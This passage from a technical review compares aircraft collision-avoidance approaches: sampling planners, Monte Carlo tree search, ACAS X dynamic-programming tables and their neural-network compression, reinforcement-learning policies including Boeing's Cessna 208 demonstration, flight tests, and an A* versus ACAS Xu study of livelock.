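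Runway incursions leave even less time, because another aircraft or vehicle enters the runway while the ownship is landing. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Landing Path Planning for Obstacle Avoidance of Civil Aircraft*, added two search strategies to RRT*. The planner chooses between them based on the complexity of the obstacles, and a final step adjusts the path so that the aircraft can fly it. They report shorter planning times and a higher success rate than with ordinary RRT* or a version that grows trees from both ends. Comparing sampling planners with each other does not show that any of them would be fast enough on a real approach.

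### Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS became well known through programs that play the board game Go. It treats avoidance as a Markov decision process and needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a possible next state and a reward. The root of the tree is the current situation, and each branch from it is an action the ownship could take now. The planner repeats four steps:

1. *Selection*: starting at the root, follow the most promising branches until reaching a node with an untried action.
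2. *Expansion*: try that action and add the resulting state to the tree.
3. *Rollout*: continue the simulation from there to a set depth, choosing actions by a simple rule, such as at random.
4. *Backing up*: add the result to the running total of every node on the way back to the root, and increase its visit count by one.

When time runs out, the aircraft takes whichever first action has the best average result. At the next decision, the planner starts again from the new situation. The planner can stop at almost any moment and still return an action, because it has averages for its actions after only a few simulations. A basic RRT, by contrast, has no complete path until the tree reaches the goal.

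Selection has to balance two aims. If the planner always followed the branch with the best average, one unlucky simulation could make it drop a good action for ever. If it divided its time equally, it would waste most of it on poor actions. The usual rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which gives each branch this score:

Q/n + C × √(2 ln N / n)

Q is the total reward from simulations that used the branch, n is the number of those simulations, and N is the number of visits to the node above. The first term is the average reward. The second term is large for branches with few visits, and the constant C sets its weight.

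Suppose every simulation ends with a result between 0 for a loss of separation and 1 for reaching the destination safely. After 20 simulations with C = 1, the three actions at the root have these scores:

| Action | Visits | Average result | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 8 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.57 |
| Fly straight | 7 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Turn right | 5 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 1.71 |

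Turning left has the best average, but the planner tries a right turn next because it has simulated fewer right turns. If that simulation returns a poor result of 0.2, the average for turning right falls to 0.55 and its score to 1.56. The score for turning left rises from 1.565 to 1.572 because N is now 21, so the next simulation starts with a left turn. Over many simulations, the tree grows deepest along the actions that consistently give good results.

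By looking several steps ahead, the planner can reject an action that looks good now but rules out better ones later. *Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes this as especially valuable when resources are limited and an early choice that uses a lot of them can prevent a useful later one. A gliding aircraft has the same problem because it has a fixed amount of height to use.

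### Planning for an uncertain intruder

Like A*, an RRT can include moving traffic by adding time to each node, but if it uses a single prediction, it ensures safety only if that prediction is correct. Suppose an intruder is flying level at the ownship's altitude and the planner predicts that it will stay there. The planner will accept either a climb or a descent that clears the predicted track. If the intruder is about to descend, descending is much worse than climbing, but the tree contains no information about that difference.

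MCTS can sample the intruder's movement separately in each simulation. If the intruder is equally likely to climb or descend, it will climb in about half the simulations of each manoeuvre and descend in the rest, so the manoeuvre's average result will reflect both possibilities.

Whether the planner can also account for the value of waiting depends on how engineers build the tree. Suppose that moving now keeps the aircraft apart in 99% of cases if the ownship goes the opposite way to the intruder, and in 80% if it goes the same way. If both cases are equally likely, moving now succeeds 89.5% of the time. Waiting five seconds succeeds 97% of the time if the ownship then moves the right way, but only 60% if it moves the wrong way.

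Tree search with random simulations can be closed-loop or open-loop. A closed-loop tree has separate branches for a climbing and a descending intruder, so the planner can choose a different response to each. Waiting then succeeds 97% of the time and is the best choice. An open-loop tree records only the ownship's actions, so the planner has to evaluate "wait, then climb" across both cases. That plan succeeds 78.5% of the time, so the planner acts at once.

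In the closed-loop tree, the early averages for waiting are too low because they include many wrong responses. They rise towards 97% as UCT selects the right responses more often. This takes many simulations, and every extra intruder movement adds branches.

Planners can also deal with uncertainty by limiting the probability of a conflict directly. In *Safety Assured Online Guidance with Airborne Separation for Urban Air Mobility Operations*, Wu, Yang and colleagues combine the position errors of two aircraft into one and test whether the probability of losing separation exceeds a set limit. Their MCTS planner treats any state over the limit as a loss of separation. In their pseudocode each action leads to a single next state, so the tree has no separate branches for different intruder movements. They also describe a chance-constrained RRT, by Luders and others, which applies a similar limit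 to the points on its path. This RRT accounts for more than one possible future but still chooses a single path for all of them.

### What tree search has achieved for aircraft

Most tests of MCTS for avoidance involve air taxis, which are small electric aircraft that would fly short trips over cities. In one test with simulated traffic over New York City, an aircraft could fly straight or turn left or right at 5° per second at each decision. The planner was limited to 100 simulations that looked three decisions ahead, or 30 that looked two ahead when no other aircraft was within 2 km. The simulations included random errors in speed and turn rate.

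Across five runs of 10,000 flights, aircraft came within half a nautical mile of each other slightly more than once per 100 flight hours. They came within 500 ft, the horizontal limit for an NMAC, between one and three times per 10,000 flight hours, although the uncertainty in that figure was larger than the figure itself. All the aircraft flew at the same height and had no separate collision avoidance system as a backup. With 30 aircraft divided between seven sectors, the planners chose actions for all of them in less than half a second.

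With 100 simulations, a planner can compare common outcomes but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a right turn leads to a collision in 1% of possible futures, and the planner uses 33 of its 100 simulations on that turn. The chance that none of the 33 includes a collision is 72%. As with the gap between the storms, the planner would need 459 simulations of the turn for a 99% chance of seeing a collision at least once. This is one reason to test the probability of a conflict directly, as Wu and colleagues do.

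Their planner can also choose any turn rate up to 5° per second in either direction. It can't try every value, so it fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to suggest promising turn rates. They compared it with a tree search limited to three actions, a tree search that picks turn rates at random, and ORCA, a geometric method in which each aircraft takes a share of the avoiding action. The tests used between 10 and 80 aircraft in a network of seven landing sites.

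All four methods brought more than 90% of aircraft to their destinations and kept the probability of an NMAC below 10%. The new planner had the lowest NMAC probability, and its flights took 9% to 15% less time than those of the three-action search. With a fixed set of turns, an aircraft keeps correcting its heading as it approaches its destination. *Variable Action Set-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm* (2025) describes the same problem in drones, which wobble when they should fly straight.

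A few percent is a very high NMAC rate for an aircraft that carries people. The planner's limit, normally set at 10%, applies to each predicted position and does not cap the risk over a whole flight. Wu and colleagues intend the planner to work above a separate collision avoidance system. They assume aircraft share their decisions, and they leave uncooperative intruders and failed communications to future work.

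Looking four steps ahead instead of two reduced the probability of an NMAC, as did raising the confidence level from 90% to 97%, but both changes increased computing time. Trying 20 turn rates at each node instead of 10 added a lot of computing time with little improvement in safety.

Adding kinds of action is harder, because the possible sequences multiply as they do in A*. If each turn can be combined with a climb, a descent or level flight, the number of possible sequences over three decisions rises from 27 to 729. *Self-organized free-flight arrival for urban air mobility* (2024) criticizes an earlier tree search with a simple set of actions mainly for this growth.

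When there are several aircraft, Wu and colleagues plan for one at a time, much as Stroeve and Kroon do with A*. Each aircraft broadcasts its choice before the next one plans. *Autonomous Decision Making for Air Taxi Networks* (2024) starts with a plan in which every aircraft takes the quickest route to its destination regardless of traffic. Tree search then refines that plan to avoid collisions, again varying the actions of only one aircraft at a time.

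Some uses of tree search allow more time or leave fast control to another system. SkyGrid's *AAM Deconfliction* describes commercial traffic software that uses tree search to coordinate flights minutes to hours ahead, while a separate planner handles conflicts in the air. Trotti's *Stochastic Constrained Optimal Control and Planning via Monte Carlo Tree Search* uses it to choose a path when sensor readings are noisy, and a conventional controller then flies the aircraft along it. Trotti also derives bounds on the search's error and proves that it is optimal with unlimited iterations, but as with RRT*, this does not guarantee a good answer by a particular time.

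Dong (2026), in *Adaptive long-range UAV flight planning using Monte Carlo search trees*, compared tree search with Batch Informed Trees, a planner from the RRT* family. Both planned a simulated medical delivery by a fixed-wing drone along a coast, with forecast winds and no-fly zones that changed over time. Tree search produced somewhat longer paths that used less energy. When a storm closed part of the route, it quickly found a safe diversion within a fixed computing limit and kept most of the energy saving. The result suggests that simulating the flight is particularly useful when the shortest path is not the one that uses the least energy, but it provides little evidence about avoiding an intruder less than a minute away.

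### Simulations for testing, and networks as guides

"Monte Carlo" refers to any calculation that uses random samples, so the term appears in both planning and safety testing. Monte Carlo planning runs simulations from the aircraft's present situation to choose its next action. Monte Carlo testing runs a finished system through many simulated encounters to estimate how often it fails. The two can overlap. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), for example, uses tree search, a planning method, to look for cases in which flight software goes wrong. The simulations a planner runs before each turn don't count as safety tests, because they all rely on the planner's own model of how the intruder will behave.

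A trained neural network can make the search more efficient. AlphaZero, the program that Google DeepMind developed for Go, chess and shogi, uses a network to suggest which moves to explore and to estimate the value of a position without a rollout. An aircraft planner could do the same with turns and climbs, using its limited simulations to test a few sensible manoeuvres instead of hundreds of possible sequences. The search would still compare these manoeuvres during the flight, but if the network gave the right one a very low rating, the planner might run out of time before trying it. Its safety would therefore depend partly on training done before take-off.

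## Policies fixed before flight: optimised tables and trained networks

A policy fixed before flight moves nearly all the computing to the ground. In the air, the aircraft's computer only has to find the action for the current state, so there is no search that might run out of time. Engineers can produce such a policy with dynamic programming, as in ACAS X, by calculating the best action for every state on a grid from an explicit model of how the aircraft move. They can also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network by trial and error in simulated encounters. Researchers have also trained neural networks to copy ACAS X tables. Unlike networks trained by reinforcement learning, these only reproduce answers that dynamic programming had already found.

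### The model behind an ACAS X table

ACAS X comes in several versions, including ACAS Xa for airliners, ACAS Xu for larger drones and ACAS Xr for helicopters. All of them issue vertical advisories, and the drone and helicopter versions also issue turns. Katz and colleagues list the state variables for each kind of advisory:

| | Vertical advisories | Horizontal advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Relative altitude | Range and bearing of the intruder |
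| Motion | Vertical rates of both aircraft | Relative heading, speeds of both aircraft |
| Countdown τ | Time until horizontal separation is lost | Time until vertical separation is lost |
| Memory | Previous advisory | Previous advisory |

A climb cannot change where the intruder is horizontally, so the vertical table replaces all the horizontal geometry with one number, the seconds left until the aircraft are horizontally close. This countdown keeps the number of variables small, but the system has to work out climbs and turns separately and then combine them.

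The transition model, which supplies the probabilities in the MDP, assumes that the intruder accelerates at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones and no preferred direction. It also treats the pilot's delay as random, giving a pilot who has not yet responded the same chance of starting to respond in each time step. TCAS instead assumes a delay of exactly five seconds.

The rewards are all penalties: a large one for a collision and small ones for issuing an alert, strengthening an advisory or reversing one. The state has to include the previous advisory because the same advisory can be a first alert or a reversal, depending on what preceded it.

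### Filling in the table backwards

Dynamic programming starts at the moment of closest approach, when the outcome is known, and works back in time. For each state s and action a it calculates

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The table stores Q(s, a), the expected total of all penalties from now on. R(s, a) is the immediate penalty, written as a negative number. The sum runs over every possible next state s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching that state, and the maximum is the value of the best action a′ available there.

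As a small example, suppose an NMAC scores −1,000 points and each climb advisory scores −10. Time moves in 10-second steps, the only actions are "no advisory" and "climb", and the previous advisory makes no difference. In state A, 10 seconds before closest approach, the ownship is just above the intruder. Without an advisory there is a 60% chance of an NMAC, which gives a value of −600. A climb advisory cuts the chance to 10%, which gives −10 − 100 = −110. The table stores both numbers, and the best value of A is −110. In state B, also 10 seconds before closest approach, the aircraft are further apart vertically, and the best action is no advisory, with a value of −5.

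Now take one step back to state C, with 20 seconds left. Either action can lead to A or to B:

| Action in C | Chance of A | Chance of B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisory | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × (−110) + 0.9 × (−5) = −15.5 |
| Climb | 2% | 98% | −10 + 0.02 × (−110) + 0.98 × (−5) = −17.1 |

The best action in C is to wait. The calculation is closed-loop because the value of A includes the option of climbing later. If the ownship could not climb once it reached A, that state would be worth −600. Waiting in C would then score −64.5 and climbing −26.9, so the system would issue an alert that was usually unnecessary.

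The resulting policy is optimal only for the stated penalties, and it can look odd. Katz and colleagues show a simplified policy that issues no advisory in a region just before impact. Neither a climb nor a descent can prevent the collision from there, so an advisory would only add its own penalty, though a pilot might reasonably want the system to try anyway.

### From the table to an advisory

In flight, the system never knows the exact state. Its tracking software produces a set of possible states s₁, s₂ and so on, each with a weight b(sᵢ) for how probable it is. ACAS X looks up the stored values for all of them and picks the action with the highest weighted average:

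a* = the action a with the largest Σ b(sᵢ) × Q(sᵢ, a)

Suppose the intruder has a 60% chance of being slightly below the ownship and a 40% chance of being slightly above. Climbing is worth −20 in the first case and −300 in the second, while descending is worth −300 in the first and −20 in the second. The averages are −132 for climbing and −188 for descending. If no advisory is worth −120 in both cases, the system waits, although it would have climbed if it had considered only the more probable state.

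This method, called QMDP, needs very little computing. But its stored values are calculated as if the state will be known perfectly from the next step onwards, so waiting can look better than it is when the sensors stay poor.

A real state also falls between grid points. Perotto's *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* reports that ACAS Xu blends the surrounding points for vertical advisories but takes the nearest point for horizontal ones. Adjustments known as online costs then change the looked-up values, for example to discourage descents near the ground. They also help coordinate two equipped aircraft. One aircraft chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other applies a large cost to every climb.

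With several intruders, the system looks up the action values for each one separately. For each action, it finds the worst value across all the intruders, then picks the action whose worst value is highest. Katz and colleagues give the example of two intruders at equal distances to the left and right. Turning either way could be equally bad, so the system chooses no manoeuvre.

### Why the tables grow so large

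Every new variable multiplies the size of the grid. In the standard horizontal table for ACAS Xu, Perotto counts 39 distances, 41 values for each of two angles, 12 for each of two speeds, 10 for the countdown and 5 previous advisories. That makes 39 × 41 × 41 × 12 × 12 × 10 × 5 = 472,024,800 states, and each state needs a value for each of five actions. Adding a second intruder's distance, angles and speed to the same grid would multiply the number of states by 786,708, which is the practical reason for looking up intruders one at a time.

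Dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of output for an earlier horizontal table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how engineers reduced this by a factor of 180 by dropping grid points where the values changed smoothly. The reduced table still had 120 million states and 600 million numbers, and took up more than 2 GB. Modern computers handle that easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted a version under 120 MB that would fit existing equipment.

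The gap between required and available memory has since narrowed but not closed. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the memory needed for the reduced system at 4 GB or more, while the latest variants of GE Aerospace's flight management computer have 512 MB. Memory is mainly a problem for the tables that advise turns. In an early version of the vertical tables, many neighbouring states had identical values, so ordinary compression was enough.

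### Training a network to copy the table

Julian and colleagues replaced the horizontal table with a neural network that takes the seven state variables and returns five values, one for each advisory. They trained it by supervised learning, using the values stored in the table as the correct outputs. Training starts from random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the difference between the network's output and the stored values.

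Mean squared error, the obvious measure of that difference, worked badly. In many states the best two advisories have almost the same value, so a tiny numerical error can reverse their order. Trained this way, the network kept the table's choice in only 72–74% of the states where the table advised a turn. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty whenever the network rated the best advisory too low or another advisory too high. With this change, small errors tended to widen the gap between the best advisory and the rest, and agreement on turns rose to 90–94%. They could not train the network only to name the best advisory, because averaging over uncertain states requires the values.

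The network took four days to train and needed 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size. It disagreed with the table in 2% of states, or roughly 2.4 million grid points. It was also 50 times slower than a table lookup, which matters because the system may have to evaluate hundreds of states within a second. Splitting it into 45 small networks, one for each combination of countdown and previous advisory, made it slightly faster than the table.

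The small networks did worse at first, partly because the optimised table had a sudden jump at the edge of the region where a penalty for ending an alert too early applied. Networks represent smooth functions more easily, and trying to fit the jump caused errors elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with a short formula. The other cause was the training measure, which widened the gap between the best advisory and the rest so much that the online costs could not change the network's choice. They therefore retrained the networks on the optimised table's choices after those costs were applied. The table below gives results from 10 million simulated encounters. A split is an alert that stops and then starts again.

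| Version | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First 45 networks | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| After removing the jump | 1.56 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| After adding online costs | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The final difference in NMACs is about 21 in 10 million encounters, so the network and the table are best treated as equal on this measure. Although the network is a copy of the table, it can still perform better in particular encounters because its output varies smoothly, while the table's jumps from one grid point to the next. In one simulated case, the network alerted seven seconds earlier and avoided an NMAC that occurred with the table.

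The table remains useful after compression because engineers can compare the network with it at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues also store corrections for the points where the two disagree. Engineers cannot check a policy from reinforcement learning this way, because it has no reference table.

### Learning from simulated encounters

Reinforcement learning appeals to researchers partly because of the table's limits. In a 2024 concept paper, Perotto proposes it for ACAS Xu, arguing that a network could use continuous measurements instead of a grid, handle several intruders at once and choose climbs and turns together. Katz and colleagues, however, describe such techniques as often brittle and in need of careful tuning before the resulting logic is safe.

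During training, a simulator sets up an encounter, the current policy chooses an action, and the simulator returns the next state and a reward. The algorithm uses that result to adjust the policy, and the cycle repeats until the encounter ends and a new one begins. Nobody has to write down the transition probabilities, but the way the simulator moves the aircraft still implies them.

*Q-learning*, which dates from the late 1980s, estimates the same quantity as the ACAS X table. After each simulated step it makes this update:

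Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state before the step, a the action taken, r the reward received and s′ the state that followed. The maximum is the highest current estimate for any action a′ available in s′. As before, γ is the discount factor. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate.

In the earlier example, suppose the current estimate for "no advisory" in state C is −50, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1. If the simulation leads to A, whose best value is −110, the estimate moves to −56. If the next try leads to B, it moves back to −50.9. After many visits, with α slowly reduced, it approaches −15.5, the value that dynamic programming calculated directly from the probabilities. To keep discovering alternatives, the algorithm sometimes takes a random action instead of the one with the highest current estimate.

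A Q-learning table would be as large as the ACAS X table, so modern versions store the estimates in a neural network. Experience in one state can then improve the estimates for similar states, but each adjustment also changes the estimates for states the simulation has not visited recently. *Deep Q-networks* reduce the resulting instability by training on a random mixture of old and new steps and by calculating the target values with a second copy of the network that is updated only occasionally.

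### Adjusting the policy directly

*Policy-gradient* methods train a network that outputs a probability for each action, or a range of likely values for a continuous action such as a turn rate. Most pair this network, the *actor*, with a second one, the *critic*, which estimates the total future reward V(s) from each state. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, a basic version calculates

δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

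θ ← θ + η × δ × ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

The first line gives δ, which is how much better the step turned out than the critic had estimated. In the second, θ is the set of the actor's parameters, η is a small step size, and π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the actor gives to action a in state s. The term ∇ ln π is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. If a left turn leads from a state rated 40 to one rated 55, with no immediate reward and γ = 1, then δ is 15 and the update makes a left turn more likely in the first state, whereas a negative δ would make it less likely.

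Large updates can ruin a good policy. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) limits them by comparing the new probability of an action with the old one. Let ρ be the new probability divided by the old, and let Â be an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average choice. PPO adjusts the parameters to maximise the average of

min(ρ × Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. If the old policy turned left 10% of the time and the turn worked well, raising the probability to 12% earns credit but raising it further earns no more.

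*Soft actor-critic* (SAC) addresses a different risk, that a policy may settle too early on mediocre behaviour. At each step it adds λ × H to the reward, where H is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across actions, and λ is the weight given to that entropy. The actor therefore keeps trying several actions until one is clearly better.

When training ends, engineers freeze the network's parameters. In flight, the network takes in a state and returns an action, but doesn't learn from the result. Any weakness left by training remains until someone retrains the network and installs the new version.

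### Separating several aircraft at once

Most early aviation work with these methods concerned traffic separation. Researchers have since applied them to terrain avoidance as well. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so for a jet, using a simulator and flight model that a company supplied.

In *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, Badea, Groot and colleagues used SAC to train one policy shared by every aircraft in a small block of airspace. Every five seconds, each aircraft could change its heading by up to 22.5° and its speed by up to a third of its speed range. In some tests it could also switch between two altitudes. The network received the ownship's speed and the direction of its target, plus five numbers for each nearby aircraft, such as its relative heading and its expected distance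 a few steps later. With four nearby aircraft, the network had 24 inputs.

If aircraft sharing a policy each collected only their own reward, they might learn to push others aside. Badea and colleagues instead gave every aircraft the sum of all the rewards. The drawback is that when two aircraft out of ten come too close, the other eight receive the same penalty, even if they did everything right. Training therefore has to average over many encounters before the effect of one aircraft's actions becomes clear. Training each aircraft separately is also difficult, according to Razzaghi and colleagues, because the environment appears to change as the other aircraft learn.

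Badea and colleagues added random position errors of up to 500 m, delays of up to 3 seconds in carrying out an action, and winds of up to 30 m/s. They report that the policy could keep aircraft safely apart under these conditions, but that control of heading, speed and altitude together left significant room for improvement.

### Boeing's policy on a Cessna 208

Boeing put a learned policy in a full-size aircraft, a single-engine Cessna 208 turboprop. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a network that steers the aircraft around one intruder and back to its original route. The network works only in the horizontal plane.

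They trained the policy with PPO in a deliberately simple simulator covering 20 km by 20 km. They capped the simulated aircraft's turn rate at 3° per second, below the real Cessna's 5°, so that the Cessna could fly whatever the policy produced. Both aircraft started on a circle and headed for its centre, which made conflicts likely. Coming within 1,000 m of the intruder scored −100, staying clear but failing to return to the route scored −10, and returning safely scored +100. Training ran for 100 million one-second steps, about three years of simulated flying.

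The average score settled at +75, which, given those three rewards, implies that between 77% and 88% of the training encounters ended safely back on the route. In a later batch of more than 10,000 random simulations, 98% did. The difference may be because the training encounters were hard by design and PPO keeps trying random variations while it trains. In most of the failures, the ownship had started too close to the intruder.

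Connecting the network directly to the aircraft's controls proved unreliable. The real aircraft responds differently from the simulated one, and the mismatch caused oscillations, which the network's own uneven commands made worse. Osipychev and colleagues therefore used the policy to write a flight plan:

1. Give the network the current state of both aircraft and read off its command.
2. Use the simple simulator to calculate where both aircraft would be one second later.
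3. Feed that predicted state back into the network, and repeat.
4. After every 20 steps, save the ownship's predicted position as a waypoint with an arrival time.

The process uses 380 passes through the network to produce 19 waypoints, then adds a twentieth from the original route. The trajectory covers 400 seconds and takes less than 60 milliseconds to compute. The aircraft's existing controller flies it and corrects small errors. People or software can inspect the path before the aircraft follows it, which would be impossible with a stream of separate turn commands.

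However, the conversion removes the policy's normal ability to respond to what the intruder does next, because all 380 steps use a prediction in which the intruder keeps flying straight. The result is an open-loop plan, much like one from A*, that stays fixed until something requests a new one. The plan lasts 400 seconds, while the training encounters ended after 300.

The 2021 flight demonstration at Grant County International Airport in Washington State showed that the system could run on a real aircraft, with software designed to take in live position reports and pass the resulting route to the controller. Integration was a large part of the work. The design assumed a single intruder that never reacts and whose position and speed are known exactly, so the demonstration did not test the system against an intruder that manoeuvres, several aircraft at once or poor sensor data. Osipychev and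 colleagues left the flight data to a separate paper, and their performance figures come from simulation. They concluded that the failure rate was too high for the system to work without a separate safety monitor.

### Flight tests from 2023 to 2026

Optimised tables have a longer flight record. A NASA drone flew with ACAS Xu in 2014, and NASA completed tests of ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, in October 2023. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) describes the 2023 tests, in which the ownship was a modified Sikorsky S-76B with a crew on board.

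In 2026 another Cessna 208 flew avoidance tests, this time with a system based on ACAS X. *Reliable Robotics flight tests validate detect and avoid capability for uncrewed aircraft* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the company flew the tests under contract to the FAA to see how such systems perform near airports. A remote pilot about 50 miles away commanded the aircraft on approaches to Hollister, California, while a Cessna 182 flew converging paths, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights*. The crews had to simulate a loss of separation without getting dangerously close, so even a successful test of this kind provides little evidence about the last few seconds of an encounter. FLYING's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X* adds that the system behaved differently near the airport than en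 route, and that the data will help the FAA write standards for drones over 55 lb.

The best-known recent flights of AI-controlled aircraft had goals other than avoidance. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, August 2026) reported that a modified F-16 had used infrared data to guide itself into position against a T-38 jet. Intercepting an aircraft requires some of the same sensing and steering as avoiding one, but the objective is the reverse. The same F-16 flew in September 2024 with a safety filter, which is software that keeps an aircraft inside set limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it passed all 14 test points, but a human pilot was flying and the filter was not a learned avoidance policy.

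### Where learned policies break

A network returns an action for any input, even one unlike anything in its training. Boeing's simulator used speeds of 50 to 100 m/s, and an airliner at 400 knots flies at more than twice the upper limit. A simple range check would catch that case. Gaps inside the ranges are harder to find, because some states come up far more often in training than others. As a policy improves, it gets into fewer close encounters, so the network trains less on the states where a mistake matters most. Cofer (2023) presented an analysis of a Boeing avoidance network, and the results fit this pattern. The network always turned away from an intruder flying close by in the same direction, but not always from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

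Simulators also leave things out. In the study by Badea and colleagues, aircraft changed heading, speed and altitude instantly. They chose this to find out how well reinforcement learning could do at best, and recommended repeating the work with realistic aircraft. A real aircraft flying at 450 knots with a bank angle of 25° takes about 20 seconds to turn 22.5°, or four of the policy's decision steps, so a last-moment turn that always works in the simulator could come far too late in the air. Dynamic programming has the same weakness, since an ACAS X table is only as good as its transition model. But that model is a short list of written assumptions that people can read and dispute, while a simulator's assumptions may be spread through its code.

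The reward can also fail to reflect what its designers wanted. Under Boeing's rewards, staying clear but missing the route scores −10. Trying to return, with a probability p of success and a breach of the separation limit otherwise, scores 100p − 100(1 − p) on average, which is better than −10 whenever p is above 0.45. Ignoring discounting, a policy that maximised this reward would accept up to a 55% risk of coming too close to get back on course. The penalty is also the same for passing at 999 m as for hitting the intruder. The high success rate suggests that the network rarely faced such a choice, but the reward would not have steered it towards the safer option.

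Badea and colleagues chose weights with a similar problem. They meant the second altitude as a last resort and set a penalty of 9 for using it, against 10 for an intrusion. If both penalties apply at every step, an aircraft that spends three steps at the second altitude loses 27 points, while two aircraft in a one-step intrusion lose 20 between them. The policy could then score better by letting the intrusion happen.

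Finally, other aircraft may not behave as they did in training. Badea and colleagues' aircraft all follow the same policy, so each one learns to rely on the others giving way as it would itself. An aircraft with a human pilot or a different system may not do so. Boeing's network was trained with an intruder that never gives way. In a head-on encounter with an intruder that flies straight, turning left is as good as turning right. But pilots who meet head-on are supposed to turn right, and if the intruder does so while the ownship turns left, both move to the same side. A new plan would help only if it came quickly, and it would still assume that the intruder was about to fly straight. ACAS X handles this case with coordination messages, which work only if the other aircraft can receive them.

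## Measured performance of planners and policies

Few studies run a planner and a policy on the same problem, and none of those below compares a search algorithm with a network trained by reinforcement learning in an encounter between two aircraft. The closest comparison is between A* and ACAS Xu, whose optimised tables come from dynamic programming. Researchers have compared learned policies with classical planners on related tasks: approach routes over populated land, a path round a fixed obstacle, and a flight between missile sites. The results depend heavily on the information each method had and how carefully its designers tuned it.

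### A* against ACAS Xu

Stroeve and Kroon built eight encounters between two remotely piloted aircraft that would collide if neither turned. Both aircraft fly level in still air. The intruder flies at 120 knots and the ownship at 120 or 140 knots, on courses that differ by 45°, 90°, 135° or 180°. Each simulation lasts ten minutes, with the predicted collision in the middle.

The study ran each encounter 100 times under each of ten sets of random conditions, for a total of 8,000 runs per system. In half of the sets both aircraft followed the guidance, and in the other half only the ownship did. The delay between guidance and turn was 1 second for an automatic response, 4 seconds for a quick remote pilot, 12 seconds for a slow one, or a random time that averaged 4 seconds. Eight of the ten sets also included sensor errors.

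| Result over 8,000 runs | ACAS Xu | A* |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a loss of well clear | 24.65% | 0% |
| Runs with an NMAC | 0.15% | 0% |
| Mean closest horizontal distance | 2.07 km | 2.14 km |
| Mean extra distance, both aircraft together | 8.5 km | 0.95 km |

The average passing distance was almost the same, so A* did not succeed simply by keeping the aircraft further apart. A* was also much less sensitive to delay. When only the ownship responded and the sensors had errors, ACAS Xu lost well clear in 27% of runs with an automatic response and 51% with a slow pilot. Under A*, the average extra distance rose from 910 m with an automatic response to 956 m with a slow pilot.

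ACAS Xu also had trouble without random errors. In 48 further runs with fixed delays and perfect sensors, it had six losses of well clear and one NMAC, while A* had neither.

### Livelock

The large extra distance mainly reflects *livelock*, in which an aircraft keeps turning away from an intruder and back towards its course without ever getting past. Suppose the ownship is flying north-east and an intruder on its right is flying north at the same speed. The cycle goes like this:

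1. ACAS Xu marks the ownship's heading as unsafe, and the pilot turns left to the nearest safe one.
2. The ownship is now flying nearly parallel to the intruder, so the predicted conflict disappears and so does the warning.
3. The pilot turns right again to get back on course, and the conflict returns.

At equal speeds, the ownship stays alongside the intruder, so the next cycle starts from almost the same position. In one run with a slow pilot, the ownship had flown an extra 15.5 km by the time the simulation stopped. A* instead turned the ownship right, towards the intruder, so that it passed more than 2 km behind. This detour added 1.8 km.

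Sensor errors sometimes broke the cycle. In one random run of the same encounter, the ownship turned right, passed behind the intruder and flew only 3.6 km farther, although it lost well clear on the way. When both aircraft followed ACAS Xu, they could weave from side to side while drifting along roughly the average of their planned courses.

Each turn in this cycle is reasonable on its own, but ACAS Xu has no information about the ownship's intended destination. Industry standards did not expose the problem either. Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) point out that detect-and-avoid standards check the avoidance manoeuvre but not the return to course. The team therefore tested standard-compliant algorithms with four aircraft in a limited airspace, and counted timeouts as well as losses of separation.

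Livelock may be less common with human pilots, who may see the pattern and wait, than with the simulated pilot, which returns to course as soon as the guidance allows. An aircraft that follows the guidance automatically has no pilot to break the cycle. Trials of ACAS Xu with human pilots did not produce livelock, though some pilots lost well clear because they turned back too soon.

### Why the terms were unequal

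A* received both aircraft's planned routes without delay, while ACAS Xu uses only measured positions and speeds. A central agent also planned for both aircraft, but this probably made little difference. In the runs without random errors, A* produced the same paths whether or not the intruder took part, because it planned the ownship's detour first and the intruder then did not need to turn. Knowing the intruder's route and the ownship's destination probably helped more. A* also started about 90 seconds earlier, which gives an aircraft at 120 knots another 5.6 km to manoeuvre.

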